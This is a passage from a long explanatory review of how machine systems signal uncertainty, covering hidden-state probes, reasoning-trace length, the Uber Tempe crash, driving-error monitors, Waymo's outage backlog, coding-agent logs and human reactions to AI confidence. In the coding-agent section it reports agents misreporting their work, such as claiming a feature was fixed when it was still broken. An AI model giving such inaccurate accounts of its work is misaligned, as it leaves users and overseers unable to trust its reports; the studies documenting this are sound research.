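The probes did much better on self-consistent errors than the findings of Yax and colleagues might suggest, perhaps partly because Tan and colleagues trained them specifically on such errors. The probes also read the hidden state after the model had written its answer, while the models in Yax and colleagues' study had to predict their accuracy beforehand. So a model's hidden states can contain some evidence against an answer it always gives, but finding that evidence may require labelled examples of such errors.

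The method in the last row of the table adds a second language model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. A probe on the second model's hidden states contributes to the score. This helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

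A second model can help even when it is smaller than the first, so the benefit can't come only from a larger model containing more facts. In one test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC for a Qwen model with 7 billion from 0.825 to 0.845. A Llama model with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both finished training before the voter ID rules changed, the second would probably accept the first one's outdated answer.

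## Whether longer reasoning works as hesitation

An ordinary network takes as long to process a baffling input as an easy one, but a reasoning model's time varies because it writes a reasoning trace before answering. It writes the trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the length can range from a few hundred tokens to many thousands. A long trace could therefore be a sign of uncertainty, like hesitation in a person. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, but the strength of this link depends on the model and the task. On factual questions, extra reasoning can also lead a model to give a confident wrong answer instead of a useful "I don't know".

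### Trace length and human response time

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's running time depends more on the hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the study covered seven kinds of problem, and the models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. This held both within each kind of problem and between kinds. Arithmetic needed the least time and the fewest tokens. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, were the most demanding.

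Question length could explain part of this match, since longer questions take longer to read and may give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between human response time and question length. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, the link between human response time and trace length was still highly significant after the researchers controlled for question length.

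Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, summarises the dispute that followed. Dujmović objected that a correlation in behaviour doesn't show that people and models work in similar ways. Vankov and colleagues found that raising the models' reasoning effort barely changed accuracy in five of six tasks. Hu argued that the traces may be partly a performance and needn't reflect how much effort the problem took to solve. De Varda and colleagues defended the match between people and models but left its cause open. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) adds that the match stays about the same whichever reasoning effort the user selects.

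Trace length can serve as a warning signal only if traces are longer when the answer is likely to be wrong. A correlation between trace length and human response time can't establish that.

### Longer traces on failed attempts

Wang tested this by reanalysing data that de Varda and colleagues had released. The main test used H-ARC, a set of 400 ARC puzzles that people had attempted 4,091 times. Across these puzzles, the trace lengths of five reasoning models correlated with the time people took at 0.16 to 0.30. The correlation was −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate trace.

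Wang then compared wrong and right attempts using Cohen's $d$, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average log length when wrong} - \text{average log length when right}}{\text{standard deviation of log length}}$$

In the four models with at least 298 scored attempts, failed traces were much longer than successful ones ($d$ = 1.47 to 3.13). People took about as long when they failed as when they succeeded ($d$ = −0.10). If the log lengths and log times follow bell curves, these figures correspond to an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.99 for the models and 0.47 for people, so trace length would have been a very good warning of failure on these puzzles, while human solving time would have been useless. However, the four models failed 80% to 95% of their scored attempts, so some estimates depend on few successes, such as QwQ-32B's 20 out of 400.

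The figure for people is near zero because two opposite effects nearly cancel. Suppose 100 people try an easy puzzle, and the 80 who solve it take 60 seconds on average while the 20 who fail take 40. Another 100 try a hard puzzle, and the 40 who solve it take 90 seconds on average while the 60 who fail take 80. On each puzzle, the people who solved it took longer than those who failed. But across both puzzles, solvers and non-solvers each average 70 seconds, because most of the failures were on the hard puzzle, which took longer.

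Wang therefore gave each puzzle its own baseline. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log t = \beta c + \gamma_{\text{puzzle}} + \text{error}$$

where $t$ is the time or trace length, $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\gamma_{\text{puzzle}}$ absorbs the difficulty of the puzzle. The coefficient $\beta$ then compares attempts on the same puzzle. It was 0.24 for people, which means that successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones. For models it was −0.27, so successful traces were about 24% shorter.

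Wang repeated the analysis on INTUIT, a test of everyday physical and social reasoning, and on Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations:

| Task | $d$, people | $d$, models | Successes compared with failures on the same problem, people | The same comparison, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| INTUIT | 0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | 11% longer (could be chance) | 28% shorter |
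| Cortes | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The Cortes result for models is fragile because each model made only five to eight errors there, and because the models' successful traces were shorter again when Wang analysed people and models together. The whole last column is also limited because each model tried each problem only once. It mostly compares a model that solved a problem with a different model that failed it, so it can't show that a given model writes more on the attempts it gets wrong.

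The uncorrected $d$ is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A long trace is a useful warning even if it is long only because the problem is hard. The correction helps explain what the length reflects, and it suggests that people and models fail differently. Some people seem to give up early. Among failed human attempts on H-ARC, the fastest quarter made a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter made 79. Accounting for the number of edits roughly halved the extra time on successful attempts.

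On H-ARC, failed traces also contained 0.43 more hedging expressions (such as "wait" and "hmm") per 1,000 characters than successful traces of the same length. On Cortes, hedging did not clearly differ, but failed traces contained more repetition.

### Why a failing model may keep writing

Wang explains the contrast in terms of the value of further work. Someone should continue while

$$\text{expected improvement from one more step} > \text{cost of that step}$$

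A person who is stuck may reasonably stop because continuing takes time and effort, but a model's training may not penalize longer reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if training rewards only right answers, regardless of length, no policy that stops after a finite number of steps on average is the best possible one. For example, if each step has a 10% chance of finding the missing idea, the chance of success is 65% after ten steps and 99.5% after 50, and it keeps rising with every further step. The proof assumes that extra steps never do harm. Real reasoning traces also end because models can handle only a limited amount of text.

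Much of a trace may be unnecessary even when the answer is right. Zhai and colleagues cut traces short and forced the model to answer. They tested four models on two sets of mathematics problems, and in six of the eight combinations, at least half of the traces that had led to right answers needed only their first step. A long trace can therefore mean that a model is struggling, or only that it is wordy.

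### How well length and wording identify errors

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested trace length on more ordinary questions, using three open models and four benchmarks of mathematics, science and trivia. The number of tokens the model wrote separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.686, slightly better than semantic entropy at 0.678, and measuring it needs no repeated sampling. The median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two distributions overlapped substantially, so a threshold on length would miss many errors and flag many right answers.

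When Braun and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC of length fell to 0.524. This comparison removes nearly all the variation in length, so the drop isn't evidence against length as a signal. The comparison is more useful for testing whether other scores add anything. A score they built from the model's internal states and next-token probabilities fell only from 0.711 to 0.693, so it contains information that length doesn't.

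The researchers also lengthened traces artificially. Gemma 4 first answered 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, with an empty trace. They then inserted counting sequences of up to 20,000 tokens ("1, 2, 3…") before the same answer and checked that the model would still have chosen it. As the padding grew, uncertainty scores that add up a value for every token rose and scores that average over tokens fell, but neither change reflected new doubt about the answers.

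Counting uncertainty words from published lists worked less well than measuring length, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.63 across the three models, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for length. These words appeared in only 4% of Gemma 4's traces on trivia questions. The lists differ from Wang's, which included casual markers such as "hmm", so the two results don't directly conflict.

Length also means different things in different models. Zhai and colleagues sorted each model's 450 attempts at competition mathematics problems into ten groups by length. The table gives the accuracy in the most accurate group and in the two longest:

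| Model | Most accurate group | Second-longest group | Longest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 62% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 91% | 51% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 69% | 84% |

An unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reason to check the answer. Zhai and colleagues describe accuracy as essentially flat for QwQ and Qwen3, which slightly overstates the case because both models were less accurate in the groups with longer traces. But most of their longest traces still led to correct answers, so a threshold suited to DeepSeek-R1 would raise many false alarms for these two models.

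Some of the collapse may come from answers cut off at the study's reported limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. That limit is puzzling, because Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words, which would normally take more tokens than the limit allows.

The user's settings also affect length. *Exstill* (2026) describes how providers sell reasoning effort as an adjustable option. Raising it from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lengthened the average answer on a mathematics competition from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. An alarm based on length would need a separate threshold for each model and setting.

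### Length as a sign of disagreement

A person might pause over a question even if it has no right answer. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight reasoning models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to follow from another. One item was how likely traffic was to be worse than usual after a highway accident. Each of the 210 items received 25 to 30 human ratings.

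The correlation between trace length and human response time was at most 0.25, which is weak but similar to Wang's results on visual puzzles. Trace length correlated more strongly with how much people disagreed about an item, reaching 0.50 for Gemini 3. Gemini 3's trace length was therefore a better guide to disagreement than people's own response times, which had a correlation of only 0.31 with disagreement.

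The models' final answers mostly showed no sign of doubt. Models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, even on items where people's ratings varied widely. Someone who saw only the rating would have missed the uncertainty that the longer trace suggested.

### Reasoning that turns doubt into a confident error

The studies so far treat length as a symptom of difficulty. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied length deliberately by asking 14 models factual questions at several levels of reasoning effort. They gave the models no search tools and told most of them to answer only when sure.

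More reasoning rarely improved accuracy by much, and in several models it increased wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, as a share of all questions, between its lowest and highest reasoning effort. The rise was 12 points for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort, so in those cases the extra reasoning removed a warning that the model would otherwise have given.

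One example from gpt-oss-20b shows how this can happen. The question was which year a researcher received an honour. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it first suggested "maybe in 2005", then produced supporting details it could not check, and finally wrote that it was "fairly sure". The answer was wrong. Across a sample of errors on SimpleQA, the final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort, so much of the longer trace came after the wrong answer.

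The effect of longer reasoning varies by model. More reasoning reduced wrong answers by about 4 points in Grok-3 mini and 12 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mostly because the models declined more questions. Claude Sonnet 4 changed little. These models date from 2025, and newer ones that decline more readily may behave differently.

Zhao and colleagues also proved why reasoning alone can't supply a missing fact. Let $A$ be the right answer, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ its final response to a question $c$. If $I$ measures how much information one thing gives about another, then

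$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

The response can't contain more information about the answer than the model already did, however long the trace. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, it follows that

$$\text{chance of not giving the right answer} \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, which could be any of 365 dates, and its training data contained nothing about it. The formula then gives at least an 88% chance that the model will fail to give the right date, and a guess would actually fail 99.7% of the time. The model would still be guessing if it reasoned for an hour before naming a date.

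Reasoning can help when it leads to new information. On a set of questions that require hard-to-find documents, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 41% to 53% with more reasoning and a search tool, and its wrong answers fell from 17% to 8%. Without search, accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by more than 10 points.

A fall in uncertainty during a trace is also a poor sign that the answer is right. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured how widely five small models spread probability over possible next tokens. This uncertainty fell during both right and wrong traces, though more steeply at first during right ones. A classifier trained on such patterns identified wrong answers to school mathematics problems with an AUROC of up to 0.807. It reached 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens, early enough to stop the model before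 it answered.

### Unfamiliar questions and hidden traces

None of these studies used inputs known to be absent from the models' training data. ARC puzzles have been public since 2019, and Kamath and colleagues say the older dataset behind their items probably appears in most models' training data. Zhao and colleagues' factual questions come closest, because many concern obscure facts, and longer reasoning often made the warning worse on those questions. Grünefeld and colleagues also tried logic problems written with unusual words. Their main classifier did worse on these than on school mathematics for four of the five models, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.67, even though they had trained it on the same kind of problem.

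Trace length seems least likely to signal an error when an unfamiliar question resembles a familiar one. A model that has learned an outdated voter ID rule may give that rule after only a short trace, just as a person may answer quickly when a new case looks like an old one. Researchers could test this by comparing trace lengths on questions whose answers changed after training and on similar questions whose answers did not.

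Users often can't read the trace. MIT News quotes de Varda as saying its reasoning tokens are "not meant for the user to see". Wang could study only models with visible traces, which excluded the leading commercial systems, and Kamath and colleagues received no traces from Claude Opus 4.6. Customers still pay for this text. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running models with reasoning switched on.

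A user can always notice the delay before an answer. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* measured this delay on multiple-choice questions about oral and facial surgery. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 when it was right. The middle half of its wrong answers took 1.8 to 4.5 seconds, and the middle half of its right answers took 1.5 to 3.4, so a user timing a single answer would learn very little about whether it was right. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, took a median of 0.2 seconds whether it was right or wrong.

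## Driving data and records of systems in use

A chatbot user can take time to check an answer, but a warning in a moving car has to reach someone within seconds. Crash investigations, recorded drives and logs of coding agents show whether machines give warnings in practice and what happens to those warnings.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, which combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

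The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its label and its earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay still. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which were the evidence that the object was moving.

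| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
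| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the road itself was familiar.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around the object, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding a collision now required harder braking than Uber allowed, which triggered what the company called "action suppression". The software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

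The car gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, as Uber had designed it to. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left and braked only after the collision.

An alert at the start of the delay would probably also have come too late, because it would have given the operator only 1.2 seconds to react. Earlier in the trip, the same operator took three seconds to take control after the system warned that it was switching itself off, though that situation was less urgent.

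The label changes began much earlier. At 2.7 seconds before impact, after several switches, the car was still about 50 metres away. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Automatic braking at that moment could have narrowly prevented the crash. However, the NTSB doesn't report how often labels switched for harmless objects. If that was common, braking at every switch would have caused the false alarms that Uber was trying to avoid.

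### Warnings that reach nobody

The rash classifier gave no sign of doubt in two of its errors, which it made with very high probabilities. Two others had lower probabilities that could have served as a warning, but the medical staff never saw those probabilities. Fixing the first kind of error would require a better measure of uncertainty, but showing staff the probabilities might be enough to fix the second.

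The Tempe crash was closer to a case in which there was a warning sign but nobody received it. The software kept changing its labels but treated each new one as a fresh start, and nothing told the operator. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) defines a silent failure as one in which a system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world. That definition would cover both this kind of failure and the kind with no warning sign, although the two need different repairs.

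A display might not have helped in Tempe, because the operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked back up about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes, which were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that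 the sensors worked perfectly.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified the pedestrian and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this result is weak evidence that the software could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

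### Monitors that predict driving errors

Engineers can train a monitor to predict when driving software will be wrong, instead of relying on one sign such as a changing label. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested such monitors on two published models. LaneSegNet maps nearby lanes using seven cameras, and VAD plans a car's path for the next three seconds.

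The monitors gave each recorded moment, or frame, a risk score. A lane map counted as a failure if its lanes were more than 0.5 metres from the true ones on average. A plan counted as a failure if its positions were on average more than 2 metres from where the human driver actually went. The AUROCs were:

| What the monitor used | Lane mapping | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the internal states were | 0.636–0.729 | 0.500–0.526 |
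| A probe trained on internal states | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs, plus vehicle state and driving command for planning | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Internal states and the information in the row above | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The planning figures in the top row use a slightly broader definition of failure, which includes new collisions with other road users.

The probes predicted failures well, but monitors without access to the internal states did better. For lane mapping, the best monitor used 167 numbers describing the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, smoothness and width, and whether any were near-duplicates. The best monitor for planning used only 24, which described the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command. Adding internal states did not clearly improve either monitor. The result was different for the language models whose internal states contained information about accuracy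 that their stated confidence lacked. A likely reason is that a lane map or a planned path contains far more detail than a single confidence rating, so it can show more signs of trouble.

Novelty scores did worse because they measure how unusual a frame is, whether or not the model gets it wrong. A sharp bend can be hard to map even if such bends are common in the training data. A strange building beside a straight road may make no difference to the lanes. With much the same features, training on labelled failures raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.753 for features from the camera images, and from 0.729 to 0.773 for features from the model's overhead view of the scene. The novelty scores also did worse partly because of how the researchers summarised the images. Averaging features over whole images gave the lowest novelty result, 0.636, and focusing on the lower part of each camera's view,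 where most of the road is, raised it to 0.679.

The high planning score could be partly circular, since the monitor receives the planned path and the definition of failure depends on that path. Advani and colleagues therefore also tested failures that depend on surroundings not included in the monitor's input. The monitor predicted contact with the edge of the road with an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.780 for the probe. For plans that passed within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, the failures most relevant to a crash like the one in Tempe, the monitor scored only 0.703 and the probe 0.705.

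Some of the other good results came from recognising turns. A monitor for detecting plans that pointed more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's direction scored 0.922. But such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone scored 0.795. On sharply curved paths, every monitor was close to chance. A safety driver would learn little from a warning that only identifies turns.

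Many failures remained after the monitors rejected the riskiest frames. In lane mapping, failures made up 32.9% of the remaining frames after the output monitor rejected a fifth of all frames, and 23.5% after it rejected two fifths. In planning, with collisions included, the failure rate fell from 31.4% of all frames to 17.1% of those left after the monitor rejected a fifth, so about 700 of the original 1,606 failures remained.

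The planning monitor was better than that sounds. Failures outnumbered the rejected frames, so even a perfect monitor rejecting the same number of frames would have missed 582 failures. About 89% of the frames the planning monitor rejected were failures, but that share would be lower on the road, where serious errors are presumably much rarer than in these data.

These results come from recorded drives, so no car changed course because of a warning. In a live trial, rejecting a plan would help only if the car had a safer alternative. The lane-mapping test also excluded frames in which no predicted lane matched a true one, and didn't count missed lanes as errors, so it left out some of the worst failures. Advani and colleagues call for further tests under distribution shift. Until someone runs them, the high scores don't show that the monitors would work in an unfamiliar city.

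### Driverless taxis that request confirmation

A driverless car that can't resolve a problem can stop and ask for help, provided someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a response.

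*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Other drivers could see that something was wrong but couldn't answer the requests.

Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive ten. If a power cut raises demand to 50 a minute, 300 requests will be waiting after ten minutes, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. Staffing for average demand fails here because the power cut affects many cars at once. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some taxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

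Waymo paused the service during the power cut, and later announced that it would give its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it could also remove useful warnings if the answers often changed what the car did. Waymo's account doesn't include how often that happened. If the answer was nearly always "go ahead", the company would lose little by dropping the check.

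### Coding agents that stop to ask

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands for a programmer, who can interrupt them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

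Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The reasons for stopping are also grounds for caution about this interpretation. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or other access. A missing password is little evidence of whether the agent's code is likely to be wrong. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

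*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found the opposite pattern, with users interrupting Claude Code more often than it asked them for clarification. The study collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns (a turn is the agent's work in response to one message), while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their prompts.

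The two studies may be counting different things. Baumann and colleagues seem to count only questions asked through a special tool, which would miss questions written as ordinary text, while Anthropic's categories look broader. The users also differ. Baumann and colleagues' programmers were early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging software. So it is unclear whether Claude Code asks more often than users interrupt. In both studies, users often had to step in themselves.

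Seeing a plan seems to help users step in early. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it changes any code. The action that ends planning made up 0.1% of all agent actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Users who interrupt at that point can redirect the agent before it does any damage, even if it has expressed no doubt about the plan.

An agent's report on its own work can also hide an error. In one of Baumann and colleagues' examples, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier version of the SWE-chat data. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a user corrected or objected to an agent's work. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported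 what it had done, for example by claiming success too early.

Tang and colleagues also found that 91.5% of the visible resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. That figure is weak evidence of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the data include only episodes in which the user objected. They leave out sessions in which the agent noticed a problem, asked about it and avoided the error, as well as sessions in which the user rewrote bad code without telling the agent.

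None of these studies tests whether agents ask when they would otherwise have made a mistake. Researchers could test this by copying sessions at the point where an agent asked a question, making the copies continue without an answer, and comparing their error rate with the rate on similar tasks where the agent didn't ask.

### What incident records leave out

Crash records have a similar gap, because they rarely include the occasions when a warning worked and no crash followed. The operator's three-second response earlier in the Tempe trip is one example, and it is public only because the same trip ended in a death.

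Two fleets could have identical crash records even if their warnings worked at very different rates. Suppose each fleet has ten crashes in which the software gave no warning. In one fleet, another 990 dangerous errors came with a warning that let someone prevent a crash, so the warnings worked for 99% of dangerous errors. In the other, only ten more errors came with such a warning, so the warnings worked for 50%.

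Records of operators taking control fill only part of this gap, because nobody sees what the car would have done if the operator had waited. Simulations like Uber's and Volvo's can estimate this, but they depend on assumptions about the sensors and how people move. To measure how well warnings work, companies would need to log every alert and request, record whether the response changed the outcome, and check a random sample of moments when the system gave no warning.

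## Experiments on how people respond to machine signals

A warning can reach people in time and still fail because they misread it or don't act on it. People look for signs of uncertainty in machines, but they tend to assume that machines are more confident than people are. Signals of uncertainty change people's impressions of a machine more reliably than they improve people's decisions.

### How people judge a machine's confidence

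*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments. In the first, 113 participants decided which image in each of a series of noisy pairs contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched two agents make the same kind of choice and rated how confident each seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers presented one agent as another person and the other as a robot, but the same program generated both agents' choices and response times, using data from people who had done the task earlier.

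Participants gave the robot an average rating of 54.2 and the person 45.7. They rated both agents lower when they responded more slowly. If the paper's times are in seconds, each extra second lowered the rating by about 11 points for the robot and 9 for the person. Participants also rated correct choices higher than wrong ones (55.3 against 44.6), which they could do because they saw the images too.

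Four further experiments varied the agents or the task:

| What the agents did | Artificial agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Found the pattern, with human response times | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Found the pattern, always in about 0.25 seconds | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| The same, with a "computer algorithm" instead of a robot | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Chose the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 |
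| Named the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The gap was smaller for general knowledge and disappeared for emotions. In the emotion experiment, participants watched both a person and the algorithm, and rated whichever they watched second as more confident. Some said afterwards that the human choices had surprised them, so seeing people make odd choices may have improved their opinion of the machine.

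The advice experiment measured participants' decisions as well as their impressions. Participants chose an image, saw what another agent had chosen, and could then change their choice. The advice differed from their first choice on 36% of trials, and they switched on about 30% of those. They switched more often when the advice came from the algorithm than when it came from the person, although the two advisers were equally accurate.

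The last experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause this effect. Participants watched two algorithms and learned after each choice whether it was right. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then set both to 65% accuracy and stopped giving feedback. Participants still rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident, at 58.9 against 55.1. A good reputation can therefore make a machine seem surer of a particular answer, even if its behaviour has not changed. The difference was smaller than the 8.5-point gap between the robot and the person, so beliefs about accuracy may not be the only cause.

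The gap between robot and person shrank as participants watched more choices but didn't disappear. Watching a machine work, including its mistakes, seems to only partly correct the assumption.

### When speed carries no information

In the experiment with human response times, a slow answer was a reasonable sign of doubt. Response time no longer indicates doubt when an agent always takes about a quarter of a second, as an ordinary image network would. Average ratings for both agents were higher in the two experiments with this fixed speed than in the one with human response times. The increase fits the tendency to interpret fast answers as confident ones, but speed may not explain all of it, because the experiments used different participants and the agents' accuracy came from a different source.

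A rash classifier always answers at the same speed, and may therefore seem confident in all its labels, including the wrong ones. Irrelevant delays can also mislead people. If a busy server delayed one label by a second, the label's apparent confidence would fall by about 11 points at the rate estimated for the robot, which is more than the gap between robot and person. Colombatto and Fleming suggest telling users how accurate a system is overall, and flagging quick answers that are less reliable than they look.

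People don't consistently interpret a chatbot's delay as doubt. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) generally took a chatbot's displayed thinking time as a sign of effort. When the chatbot presented itself as an expert, they said they trusted its suggestions more. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), trust stayed high even when replies took 20 seconds. But *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that slower replies made animated conversational characters seem less competent.

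In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers appeared gradually on screen. The length of the wait didn't affect their votes.

Given these mixed reactions, a reasoning model's delay may not warn users the way human hesitation does. DeepSeek-R1's longest reasoning traces led to wrong answers more often than its shorter ones. A user who takes a long wait as a sign of careful work would therefore trust the model more when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

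### AI advice and "I don't know"

A widely shared news story from July 2026, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), reported that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The story was based on *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 people. The figures don't all describe the same group, because the "I don't know" rates come from one experiment, the confidence ratings come from another, and the accuracy figures pool several groups that weren't paid for right answers.

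The researchers chose the questions so that the advice would be wrong. All six were about visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character called Monica drives in the comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Its answer for Monica's car, given with no sign of doubt, was a Fiat 500, but the car is a Toyota Aygo. In four of the five experiments, participants saw recorded answers of this kind instead of live ones.

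The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what AI advice does in general, because almost anyone who followed this advice would be wrong. Three stronger models the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative. These answers became less common when people had to request the advice, and fell from 35% to 1% when it appeared automatically.

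Answering was often sensible given participants' mistaken belief that they were probably right. Unpaid participants lost nothing by answering wrongly. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. In one paid group with access to advice, average confidence was 73.5%, which implies an expected gain of 4.7 cents per question. But participants were right only 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, so they would have lost about 6.4 cents per question. The corresponding loss without advice was about 1.3 cents.

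Paying participants helped a little. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the payments before every question, those with access to advice asked for it less often, declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, and improved their accuracy from 11% to 16%. Paid participants without advice declined 41% of questions.

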